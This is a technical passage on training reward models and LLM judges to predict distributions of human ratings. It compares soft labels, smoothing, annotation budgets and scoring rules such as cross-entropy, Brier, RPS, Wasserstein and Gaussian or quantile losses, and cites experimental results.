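With this loss, a model can learn a distribution even when each item has only one hard label, because it pools similar items. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a different long, heavily formatted answer, and 200 of them dislike the one they rate. If the model can't distinguish the answers, it has to give them all the same prediction $p$, and its total loss is $-200\log p_{\text{dislike}} - 800\log p_{\text{like}}$. Because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, this loss is lowest when the model predicts 20% dislike and 80% like.

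This works as long as the model can't memorise each answer separately. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs with roughly 50 human labels each, using only one label drawn at random from each image's votes. With a new draw before every pass through the training images, the average cross-entropy against the human distributions for held-out images was 0.503 (lower is better). Keeping the same draw for 5, 10 and 50 passes, which gives the network more chances to memorise it, raised the cross-entropy to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 respectively.

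Another way to use several votes is to draw one at random as the label each time an item comes up in training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that this gives the same expected loss and gradient as soft labels, but with extra noise. If $q$ is the soft label, the average squared length of the gradient grows by $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$, which is 0 for a unanimous item and 0.48 for a 60/40 split. The noise did no harm in their experiments. With all votes available, random draws scored 0.505 and soft labels 0.510, compared with 0.728 for majority votes (lower is better). With only five votes per image, random draws scored 0.560 and soft labels 0.586, perhaps because a changing label is harder to memorise than a fixed histogram. The five-vote comparison used five training runs per method, too few to establish such a small difference. Both methods beat majority votes by much more, and even soft labels from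 five votes did better than majority labels from all the votes.

Pooling has a cost, which the law of total variance makes precise. Write $h$ for everything the model can distinguish about an item $x$. The variance that the model learns is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) \mid h\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] \mid h\big).$$

The first term is the average disagreement about a single item. The second comes from differences between the means of items the model can't tell apart. For example, a weak model may not be able to distinguish correct proofs from subtly wrong ones. If everyone gives the correct proofs a 5 and the wrong ones a 1, and there are equally many of each, the model predicts a 50/50 split between 5 and 1 for every proof. The predicted variance is 4, even though people agree on the score of each one.

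With one rating per item, the developer can't detect this mistake, because truly divisive proofs would produce the same mixture of 1s and 5s. A second independent rating of each item distinguishes the two cases, because half the squared difference between the two ratings equals, on average, the first term. That term is 0 for the proofs and would be 4 if people were evenly split over each one. The model would still predict 50/50, but the developer would know to look for a stronger model or better inputs instead of concluding that the public is divided.

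### Smoothing a small histogram

Sometimes a developer needs a reasonable estimate for one item from only a few votes. If all five raters choose category 5, the raw histogram puts its probability at 1 and every other category's at 0, which is almost certainly too extreme. Smoothing moves the histogram towards the overall distribution of ratings in the training set:

$$\tilde{q}_k = \frac{n_k + m\pi_k}{n + m},$$

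where $\pi_k$ is the overall share of category $k$, and $m$ is the number of imaginary votes that the developer adds in those proportions. With five votes for category 5, an overall share of 0.30 and $m = 2$, the result is (5 + 0.6)/7 = 0.80. A category with no votes and an overall share of 0.10 gets 0.2/7, or about 0.03.

The best $m$ depends on how much items differ. For yes/no labels, if the true share varies between items with variance $\tau^2$ around an overall share $\pi$, a standard choice is

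$$m = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\tau^2} - 1.$$

If 20% of people dissent overall, and the share varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, then $m$ = 0.16/0.04 − 1 = 3. An item with no dissenters among three raters then gets an estimated dissent share of 0.6/6, or 10%. If the share varied less between items, $m$ would be larger and the three votes would count for less.

Lyu and colleagues choose how much to smooth with a leave-one-out test. They set aside one rating, build the smoothed histogram from the item's other ratings, and check how well it predicts the held-out rating. They smooth the targets only for unordered categories, and train on the raw ratings for ordered scales.

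Smoothing isn't free. If the whole population would give an item a 5, the smoothed target in the first example is still 0.80, and a model that sees thousands of similar items will learn 0.80 instead of 1. Raw labels would have averaged out to the right answer. So smoothing helps most when the model is likely to memorise individual histograms, and can hurt when it already pools well. (Chen and colleagues deal with the same sampling error by training against deliberately perturbed histograms.)

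Label smoothing, a more familiar technique, mixes each hard label with a uniform distribution. This makes every label less certain by the same amount, whether or not people disagreed about the item. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's main comparison, where lower scores are better, label smoothing scored 0.626, compared with 0.728 for majority votes and 0.510 for soft labels.

### Dividing the annotation budget

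A budget of 3,000 ratings could cover 3,000 items once, 1,000 items three times or 300 items ten times. For learning what a type of response has in common, more items are usually better. If the developer estimates the average rating for a group of similar items from $N$ items with $n$ ratings each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right) = \frac{n\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{B},$$

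where $\tau^2$ is the variance between items' true means, $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within an item, and $B = Nn$ is the total number of ratings. For a fixed $B$, this is smallest at $n = 1$. In the example with 20% dissent, $\tau^2$ is 0.04 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.12, so the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with one rater per item, 0.9 with three and 1.3 with ten. A second rating of an item partly repeats what the first one showed, while a rating of a new item also brings in a new item.

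The best number of raters per item rises when new items are expensive. If preparing an item costs $c$ and each rating costs $d$, the best number is $\sqrt{c\sigma^2/(d\tau^2)}$. For example, if writing a prompt and checking its responses costs as much as three ratings, and $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 3$, the formula gives $\sqrt{3 \times 3} = 3$ raters per item. This is only a rough guide, because a neural network does more than average over fixed groups.

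Two recent experiments each varied only one side of the trade-off between votes per item and number of items. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept the number of images fixed and raised the votes per image tenfold, from 5 to 50, which improved the score of a method that cycles through the votes from 0.565 to 0.524. Lyu and colleagues varied the number of training items on DynaSent, a sentiment dataset. Going from 100 to 1,000 items improved the Brier score of a fine-tuned judge from 0.510 to 0.451. A simple recalibration of the judge's output probabilities only improved from 0.501 to 0.491, because a method with few adjustable parameters gains less from extra items. Since the tasks and scores differ, we can't tell from these results whether more votes or more items would be the better use of the same budget.

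The developer can avoid most of the compromise with a mixed design, collecting one or two ratings for most training items and ten or more for a random subset. The subset shows how much of the predicted spread is disagreement about individual items, and provides more reliable histograms for choosing $m$ and testing. It should be random because a subset chosen for its disagreement, like the HelpSteer2 responses that received extra raters, would make the population look more divided than it is.

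## Choosing a loss for rating scales

On a scale with a few fixed steps, such as 1 to 5, a model can output a probability for every rating, and the loss compares these probabilities with the ratings people gave. Cross-entropy, the Brier score and the ranked probability score (RPS) are all strictly proper, but they differ in which errors they penalize most and how quickly training corrects those errors. Some researchers have also trained with the Wasserstein distance, which can remove minority opinions from the model's predictions when each item has only a few raters.

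In the formulas below, $p_k$ is the model's probability for rating $k$, $q_k$ is the share of raters who chose it, and $K$ is the number of ratings on the scale.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

The cross-entropy for one item is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k q_k \log(q_k/p_k)$, is the same loss minus the entropy of the ratings, so both have the slope $p_k - q_k$ with respect to logit $k$. KL divergence is easier to interpret because a perfect prediction always scores zero, while the lowest possible cross-entropy depends on how much people disagree.

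Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities the model gives to ratings that somebody chose. If everyone gives a 5 and the model puts 0.6 on 5, the loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 is on 4 or on 1. The loss also has no upper limit. The loss on a single rating is 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 1%, and 6.9 if the model gave it 0.1%. But the slope of the loss with respect to each logit always lies between −1 and 1, so one careless rating can raise the reported loss a lot without causing an equally large update.

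This steep rise makes cross-entropy sensitive to rare ratings. Suppose 2% of people give a response a 1 and the rest give it a 5, but the model gives a rating of 1 a probability of only 0.1%. The KL divergence is 0.041. If people split evenly between 1 and 5 and the model is off by the same 1.9 percentage points, the divergence is 0.0007, about 57 times smaller. This sensitivity is useful to a developer who needs to predict rare but serious objections.

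The order of the two distributions matters because the reverse divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to a rating that nobody in the sample chose. A softmax gives every rating some probability, and three raters can choose at most three of the five ratings, so without smoothing the reverse divergence is infinite for every item with three raters.

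*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) uses forward KL to fit language models to surveys of Americans. The prompt describes a group, such as people who live in the South, and asks a multiple-choice question. The model's probabilities for the answer letters are its prediction of how that group's answers are distributed. Suh and colleagues chose forward KL because it is large when many people pick an answer that the model gives little probability. Training therefore pushes the model to cover all the common answers instead of concentrating on one.

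To stabilise training, Chen and colleagues add cross-entropy against the majority label to the KL divergence from the histogram. In their main setting, the KL term has weight 0.8 and the cross-entropy term has weight 0.2. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, this sum has the same gradient as a single cross-entropy against the mixture $0.8q_k + 0.2r_k$, where $q_k$ is the histogram's share for rating $k$, and $r_k$ is 1 for the majority rating and 0 for the others. The loss is lowest when the model predicts this mixture. For a 60/40 split, the mixture is 68/32, so the extra term makes the model understate the minority's share.

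With the language model Qwen2.5-7B on the SummEval news summaries, removing the KL term raised the divergence from human ratings from 0.52 to 0.75, while removing the majority term raised it only to 0.54. The difference comes from the targets, because the KL term uses the histogram and the majority term, a cross-entropy loss, uses only the majority label. The result doesn't show that KL divergence is a better loss than cross-entropy, since the two would train the model identically with the same target.

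### The Brier score

The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted and observed shares:

$$\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

We can score a single rating by replacing $q_k$ with 1 for the rating the person gave and 0 for the others. Averaging these scores over raters gives the formula above plus $\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$, which doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

The Brier score is never more than 2, so a few careless ratings can't dominate the total. An error of a given size adds the same amount to the average loss whether the rating is rare or common. Predicting 0.1% instead of 2% adds 0.0007, the same as predicting 48.1% instead of 50%. The disadvantage is that training does little to correct predictions for rare ratings, since missing a 2% minority entirely adds only 0.0008.

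The slope for each logit is

$$2p_k\Big[(p_k - q_k) - \sum_j p_j(p_j - q_j)\Big].$$

The factor $p_k$ at the front makes the slope small for any rating the model gives little probability, even if everyone chose that rating, whereas the slope of cross-entropy has no such factor.

### Losses that use the order of the ratings

If someone shuffled the five labels on the scale, neither the KL divergence nor the Brier score would change. Losses that take account of the order compare cumulative shares instead. Let $F_k = p_1 + \dots + p_k$ be the predicted share of ratings at or below $k$, and let $G_k = q_1 + \dots + q_k$ be the observed share. Then

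$$\text{squared cumulative distance} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(F_k - G_k)^2, \qquad \text{Wasserstein distance} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|F_k - G_k|.$$

The RPS applies the squared formula to one person's rating, so $G_k$ is 0 below that rating and 1 from there upwards. Its average over raters is the squared cumulative distance plus $\sum_k G_k(1-G_k)$, which again doesn't depend on the model. Each term is a squared error on a yes/no question such as "Is the rating 2 or lower?", so the RPS for a five-point scale adds up four of these errors. (The version for continuous scores is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS.)

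The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. The two formulas above match this definition because $|F_k - G_k|$ is the amount of probability that has to cross the boundary between $k$ and $k+1$. On a 1–5 scale, moving all the probability by one step gives a distance of 1.

The table compares some predictions for response B, which half the raters gave a 1 and half gave a 5:

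| Prediction | KL divergence | Brier distance | Squared cumulative distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 1, half on 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% on each rating | 0.916 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Half on 2, half on 4 | infinite | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| All on 3 | infinite | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| All on 1 | infinite | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

All four losses score the uniform prediction well ahead of a confident 3, but they differ on the prediction that puts half its probability on 2 and half on 4. The two losses that use the order of the ratings score it better than a confident 1, because each of its two peaks is only one step from where it should be. The Brier distance scores the confident 1 better, because that prediction puts probability on a rating people gave.

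The effect of order is clearest when people agree. If everyone chose 5, predicting 4 with certainty gives a loss of 1 under both the RPS and the Wasserstein distance, and predicting 1 with certainty gives a loss of 4. For both predictions, the Brier score is 2 and cross-entropy is infinite. The losses that use the order therefore penalize a near miss less than a large error, which helps when a model has too little data to be exactly right.

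Accounting for the order of the ratings doesn't help with every mistake. For response B, both cumulative losses give the same score to any prediction that puts all its probability on a single rating, such as a confident 1 or a confident 3, because its cumulative probability is off by one half at each of the four boundaries between ratings.

Both formulas also give every step on the scale equal weight. If 1 means "clearly harmful", the boundary between 1 and 2 may matter more than the one between 4 and 5. To emphasise serious objections while still respecting the order of the scale, the developer can multiply each squared gap by a positive weight, such as 5 for the first boundary and 1 for the others. The weighted loss is still strictly proper, because the true distribution minimises every term separately.

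### How quickly each loss corrects a confident mistake

Suppose the model puts 98% on a rating of 3 and 0.5% on each of the others, but everyone gave a 5. Training moves each logit against its slope:

| Slope for the logit of rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.980 | 0.005 | −0.995 |
| Brier score | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0.048 | −0.010 | −0.020 |
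| RPS | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.029 | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.005 | −0.010 |

Cross-entropy corrects the mistake much faster than the Brier score or the RPS, since its slope for rating 5 is about 50 times as steep. The RPS raises 4 about half as strongly as 5 and barely changes 1 and 2. The Brier score raises 1, 2 and 4 equally, even though 1 is the furthest from the ratings people gave.

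A new output layer usually starts close to a uniform prediction, where all the slopes are reasonably large. LLM judges are more likely to start with confident mistakes. Before training, the Qwen2.5-7B judge that Chen and colleagues tested had an average KL divergence of 4.94 from the human ratings on SummEval. A uniform prediction on a five-point scale has a KL divergence of at most $\log 5$, or 1.61, so the judge must often have put almost no probability on ratings that people gave.

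Small gradients slow training but don't have to prevent it. Lyu and colleagues successfully used the RPS to train corrections to overconfident judges. They used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each update according to the recent size of the gradients. This partly compensates for gradients that are small on average, but confident mistakes still have less influence than under cross-entropy. A developer who sees slow progress could train with cross-entropy first and then switch to the RPS.

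### Why Wasserstein distance misleads with few raters

The Wasserstein distance is a sensible way to compare two known distributions, but it causes problems when the developer has only a sample of ratings, as in almost every preference dataset.

Take a yes/no question on which 60% of people say yes. Each item has one label, and the model predicts a share $p$ of yes answers. The distance is $1-p$ if the label is yes and $p$ if it is no, so the expected loss is

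$$0.6(1-p) + 0.4p = 0.6 - 0.2p.$$

The expected loss falls until $p = 1$, so predicting that everybody says yes gives the lowest expected loss, 0.40. Predicting the true share, 0.6, gives 0.48. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) give this example in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* and prove that the problem is general.

For a yes/no question, the Wasserstein distance is the absolute difference between the predicted and observed shares of yes labels. Minimising absolute error gives a median, so the model learns the median observed share over repeated samples of raters, while the true share is the mean. Suppose a minority of 20% would answer yes and three people rate each item. Just over half of the items would then get no yes labels, so the median observed share is zero. Predicting zero has an expected loss of 0.200, which is lower than the 0.205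 for predicting the correct 20%.

The same calculation gives the best prediction for other numbers of raters:

| Raters per item | True minority 10% | True minority 20% | True minority 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The bias doesn't shrink steadily as raters are added. With four raters, the prediction that minimizes the loss for a 20% minority is 25%, and with six raters, it is 33% for a 40% minority. Collecting more items with the same number of raters doesn't help, because it only brings the model closer to the same biased prediction.

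On a longer scale with one label per item, the distance between the prediction and a rating $y$ is $\sum_k p_k|k-y|$. Averaging over people gives

$$\sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}|k - Y|.$$

This loss is linear in the predicted probabilities, so the model minimizes its expected loss by putting all the probability on a single rating, the median, which has the smallest average distance from people's ratings. For response B, every rating has the same average distance, 2, so every prediction has the same expected loss and training gets no useful signal.

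Squaring the gaps fixes the problem, because squared error gives the mean of $s$ instead of its median. That mean is the true share, even with a single rater per item. On a longer scale, the same applies to each cumulative share. Bellemare and colleagues call the squared cumulative distance the Cramér distance. They proved that, among losses that raise the cumulative gaps to a power, only squaring gives the correct gradient on average from samples.

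The bias also appeared in training. In one experiment, the possible outcomes were 0, 1 and 10, and the model had to give 1 and 10 the same probability. Training the model to minimise the Wasserstein distance to one sample at a time put most of the probability on 0. The result was further from the true distribution, even in Wasserstein distance, than the prediction that minimised KL divergence.

In a more realistic experiment, a network predicted a song's release year, from 1922 to 2011, using 90 measurements of the song. Each song had only one label, its release year. Training with the squared cumulative distance gave the lowest squared error and the lowest Wasserstein loss on test songs. Training with the Wasserstein distance did significantly worse on both. The squared cumulative distance did slightly worse than KL divergence on log score, which KL training directly minimises.

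Adding cross-entropy reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Bellemare and colleagues note that two earlier groups needed a mixture of KL divergence and Wasserstein distance to get good results. In the 60/40 example with one label per item, giving cross-entropy and the Wasserstein distance equal weight moves the best prediction from 100% to about 65%, whereas cross-entropy alone gives 60%.

### Wasserstein distance as a measure of fit

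With many raters per item, the observed shares are close to the true ones, and the bias mostly disappears. Suh and colleagues trained with KL divergence but evaluated with Wasserstein distance because it accounts for how far apart the answers are. Their training data came from 3,229 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They tested on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 questions from other Pew surveys, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

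Two reference values make the distances on OpinionQA easier to interpret. A uniform prediction had an average distance of 0.178 from the human answers, and resampling the original respondents gave a distance of 0.031, which reflects sampling error. With the best prompt for each, the four language models had distances between 0.138 and 0.173, so the weakest was barely better than a uniform prediction. After training, the distances fell to between 0.094 and 0.106.

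Training closed about half to three fifths of the gap between a uniform prediction and a fresh human sample. On the General Social Survey, the trained models had distances of 0.096 to 0.121, compared with 0.208 for a uniform prediction. Suh and colleagues report an overall improvement of 32–46% over the strongest baselines, but comparing each model with its own best prompt gives 32–42%. The experiment shows that KL training can reduce a distance that depends on the order of the answers, even though the loss ignores that order. It doesn't show whether training with the RPS would have worked better.

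### An early reward model with a transport loss

*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first reward models trained on the distribution of people's judgments. The model predicts the share of judgments in each of six categories, which combine three levels of helpfulness with "harmless" or "harmful". Each category has a reward, from 1 for helpful and harmless to −3 for unhelpful and harmful. The loss is an optimal transport cost, a general form of the Wasserstein distance in which the developer sets the penalty for moving probability between any two categories. Li and colleagues set this penalty to the difference between the two categories' rewards.

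One argument against cross-entropy is that it ignores how far a wrong prediction is from the true rating. Suppose 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless, and 10% find it harmless but only moderately helpful. One model wrongly predicts that the 10% find it unhelpful but harmless, and another predicts that they find it unhelpful and harmful. Cross-entropy is infinite for both predictions because neither gives any probability to the 10%'s actual rating, but the transport cost is higher for the second.

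The argument supports using some loss that reflects how different the categories are, but not necessarily this one. "Unhelpful and harmless" and "helpful and harmful" both have a reward of −1, so this loss doesn't penalize moving probability between them, and the model could confuse a useless answer with a dangerous one.

Li and colleagues had no suitable crowd data, so they used a commercial language model to generate the preference data. They asked it to estimate how people would divide between the categories for 24,000 responses. They then had it play several characters, such as a strict scientist and an impulsive teenager, and used the characters' choices to adjust the estimates. They acknowledge that this introduces the language model's biases.

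Human evaluators compared the policies trained with the different reward models. On prompts from a new dataset, they chose the response from the optimal transport version 29.7% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the Wasserstein version, 17.8% for cross-entropy and 17.0% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The language model without this training got the remaining 13.6%. The optimal transport and Wasserstein losses are very similar, so the gap of nearly eight points between them suggests that chance or training details may have mattered as much as the choice of loss. The evaluators judged the final responses, so the comparison doesn't show which reward model best predicts how people disagree.

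### Comparing losses on human ratings

Lyu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, using human ratings from several datasets. They trained a small correction inside a frozen LLM judge and compared the RPS with cross-entropy, using the same correction design for both. Their main metric was the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted distribution $p$ and the observed distribution $q$. This distance is the square root of the average of the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.83.

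On their main judge, training with the RPS instead of cross-entropy lowered the mean Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.389 to 0.370, with an improvement on all 11 ordered rating tasks. Three other judges gave similar results:

| Judge | Cross-entropy | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (main) | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.403 | 0.385 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.387 | 0.367 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.357 | 0.341 |

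Across all four judges, the RPS did better in 39 of 42 comparisons, and 30 of these improvements were statistically significant. However, the judges share the same datasets, so the comparisons aren't independent.

The advantage nearly disappears when Lyu and colleagues score the predictions against individual ratings. On the main judge, RPS training improved the average RPS by only 0.002, doing better on eight tasks and worse on three. The score improved from 0.580 to 0.554 for the coherence of news summaries but worsened from 0.610 to 0.645 for the overall quality of conversations. RPS training should have an advantage on this measure because it uses the same measure as its loss, so the small difference is weak evidence for preferring it.

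The Jensen–Shannon distance may exaggerate the benefit because most of these tasks have only three raters per item. Like the Wasserstein distance, it can be lower for a wrong prediction than for the correct one when the observed histogram comes from a small sample. In the example with three raters and a 20% minority, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the observed shares is 0.20 for a model that predicts no dissent and 0.22 for a model that correctly predicts 20%. A loss that makes predictions too concentrated could therefore improve this measure without bringing them closer to what the population thinks.

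Smoothing may also explain part of the result. Lyu and colleagues define cross-entropy on smoothed histograms and the RPS on raw ratings. Smoothing spreads the targets out, and the Jensen–Shannon distance to a small sample can penalise that. A fairer comparison would train both losses on raw ratings and test them on items with many more raters.

For categories without an order, Lyu and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the Brier score on three tasks, using a single training run for each. Training with the Brier score lowered the Jensen–Shannon distance on all three: from 0.200 to 0.196 on ChaosNLI, from 0.292 to 0.267 on DynaSent, and from 0.345 to 0.341 on Scruples, which contains moral judgments about everyday situations. But the Brier score measured on individual labels improved only on DynaSent, from 0.455 to 0.446. They kept cross-entropy as their default for unordered categories,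 and these results give little reason to choose differently.

### Matching the loss to the scale

For an ordered scale, the RPS is a reasonable choice when nearby ratings mean similar things and the developer cares more about large errors than about exact shares. Cross-entropy is better suited to predicting rare ratings, and it corrects confident mistakes faster. A developer who wants both can add them together:

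$$-\log p_y + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(F_k - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\big)^2,$$

where $y$ is one person's rating, $\mathbf{1}[y \le k]$ is 1 if that rating is at most $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. The true distribution minimises the expected value of both parts, so the sum is strictly proper for any positive $\lambda$. The developer can choose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out ratings, ideally with a proper score that reflects how they will use the predictions.

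Some rating forms include an answer that doesn't belong on the scale. In the surveys that Suh and colleagues used, for example, people could refuse to answer, and rating tasks often include "not sure". Cross-entropy can treat this as another category, but the RPS would need to give it a position, and putting it after 5 would imply that refusing is closer to "excellent" than to "poor". The developer can avoid this by having the model separately predict the chance that a person gives a rating and the distribution of ratings among those who do. Cross-entropy can train the first prediction on everyone's answers, and the RPS can train the second on the ratings alone.

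## Choosing a loss for continuous scores

Some rating forms use a slider instead of a few fixed steps, and some datasets combine several ratings into one score with decimals. A model can't output a separate probability for every score on a continuous scale, so it has to describe the distribution another way, such as with a mean and a width or a list of percentiles.

We can compare the options using a response that half the raters score 0 and half score 1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

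### Fitting a Gaussian

The simplest option is for the model to output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each item. The loss for a rating $y$ is the log score of a Gaussian with those values:

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

For the divided response, the average of $(y-\mu)^2$ over raters is $(\mu-0.5)^2 + 0.25$. The loss is therefore lowest at $\mu = 0.5$, and setting its slope with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero then gives $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, or $\sigma = 0.5$. The resulting bell curve peaks at 0.5, where nobody voted, and puts 38% of its probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Another 32% falls below 0 or above 1, outside the slider's range.

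A flat prediction over the whole scale would do better than the best Gaussian. Its density is 1 everywhere, so its log score is 0, compared with 0.73 for the Gaussian. The log score is strictly proper, but minimizing it is only guaranteed to recover the true distribution if the model can represent that distribution.

Differentiating the loss shows how training reaches this result:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

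At $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a rating of 0 gives a slope of 2 for the mean and a rating of 1 gives −2, so the two slopes cancel. Every rating is exactly 0.5 from the mean, so the slope for the variance is zero, and collecting more ratings won't change the prediction.

### When high variance slows the learning of the mean

The slope of the loss with respect to the predicted mean has $\sigma^2$ in the denominator, so the model learns the mean more slowly for items where it predicts a wide spread. If the predicted mean is 0.1 above a rating, the slope is 0.4 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 40 when $\sigma$ is 0.05.

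This weighting makes sense if people are divided, because one rating from a divided group is weak evidence about the group's mean. But early in training, $\sigma$ may be large only because the model hasn't learned the item yet. If $\sigma^2$ matches the squared error, the slope becomes $1/(\mu - y)$. An error of 0.5 then gives a slope of 2 and an error of 0.05 gives a slope of 20, so training mostly improves predictions that are already good.

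*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on a sine curve with very little noise. "Heteroscedastic" means that the spread varies between inputs. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, the network still fit poorly after 10 million updates because it had fitted part of the curve closely and treated the rest as noise.

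Their remedy is to multiply each item's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and to treat this multiplier as a constant when computing gradients. The slope for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary Gaussian loss, and $\beta = 1$ gives the mean the same slope as squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with 0.5, which reduces the hundredfold difference in the example above to a tenfold one. If the model is flexible enough, the weighting doesn't change the best $\mu$ and $\sigma$, because rescaling a slope doesn't move the point where it is zero. The weighted loss no longer measures prediction quality, so the developer should track progress with the original loss.

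On a simulated robot-arm task, $\beta = 0.5$ lowered the error of the predicted mean from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and improved the likelihood. Across 12 standard regression datasets, the ordinary Gaussian loss was among the statistically best methods for predicting the mean on five, $\beta = 0.5$ on seven, $\beta = 1$ on nine, and plain squared error on all 12. Learning the spread can therefore still make the mean somewhat less accurate.

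### A Gaussian reward model

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict a Gaussian distribution for each of the dataset's attributes. The model outputs the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation. Using the logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive.

They compared two losses. One is the Gaussian log score. The other draws a random score $r = \mu + \alpha\sigma$, where $\alpha$ comes from a standard bell curve, and penalises its squared distance from the label $R$. This is the improper rule that made a model predict 3 for a response with ratings of 1 and 5. For a Gaussian, the average penalty is

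$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha[(\mu + \alpha\sigma - R)^2] = (\mu - R)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

so training pushes the spread towards zero however much people disagree.

They evaluated the models on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs of responses and tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher. They started from two existing reward models, Skywork and FsfairX:

| Output and loss | From Skywork | From FsfairX |
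|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| One number per attribute | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Gaussian, squared error on a random draw | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Gaussian, log score | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The improper loss gave the best ranking accuracy. Lou and colleagues suggest this may be because the noise made the model more robust. They used the log-score version wherever they needed the spread. That version ranked responses slightly less accurately than a model with one number per attribute, but the gaps of 0.3 and 0.7 points are not much larger than the variation they report between runs.

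HelpSteer2 is not an ideal dataset for learning about disagreement, because its creators filtered much of it out. The predicted spread seems to depend partly on what the model doesn't know. It was much larger on arithmetic, which Lou and colleagues chose because language models handle it badly.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

A mixture can represent the split, because it adds several bell curves together:

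$$p(y) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{N}(y;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2).$$

The model outputs a weight $w_j$, a mean and a width for each curve, and the weights add up to 1. Two equally weighted curves with means of 0 and 1 put the peaks where people voted.

The main risk is that the curves become infinitely narrow. If both have a width of 0.1, the average log score for the divided response is −0.69. It falls to −2.99 at a width of 0.01 and to −5.30 at 0.001, and there is no lower limit. A single Gaussian has the same problem when all the ratings are identical. A mixture is more prone to it because one curve can narrow onto a popular value, such as 0.5 on a slider, while the others cover the remaining ratings.

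Setting a minimum width prevents this. The developer could also score the probability of a small interval instead of the density at a point. If the slider records hundredths, a rating of 0.70 covers values between 0.695 and 0.705. The probability of that interval can't exceed 1, so the loss can't fall below zero.

Mixtures can also fail to separate the groups. If two curves start with the same mean, width and weight, they receive the same gradients and stay identical, so the model behaves as if it had only one. Starting them with different means avoids this. The curves' numbering is also arbitrary, so curve 1 may describe the critics of one response and the admirers of another.

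### The quantile loss

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies. The model can output a list of quantiles, such as the 5%, 10% and 15% points, without assuming any overall shape. For level $\tau$ and prediction $q$, the quantile loss, or pinball loss, is

$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

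At $\tau = 0.5$, this loss is half the absolute error. At $\tau = 0.25$, a prediction that is too high has three times the loss of one that is too low by the same amount.

To see why this finds the quantile, raise $q$ slightly. The loss rises by $1-\tau$ per unit for ratings below $q$ and falls by $\tau$ per unit for ratings above it. If $F(q)$ is the share of ratings below $q$, the average slope is

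$$(1-\tau)F(q) - \tau(1 - F(q)) = F(q) - \tau,$$

which is zero when a share $\tau$ of the ratings lies below $q$.

For the divided response, $F(q)$ is 0.5 everywhere between 0 and 1. At $\tau = 0.25$ the slope there is +0.25, so training lowers the prediction to 0. At $\tau = 0.75$ it is −0.25, so training raises the prediction to 1. With 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95, nine predictions end up at 0 and nine at 1, which recovers both groups. The median prediction can end up anywhere between 0 and 1, because its slope is zero throughout that range.

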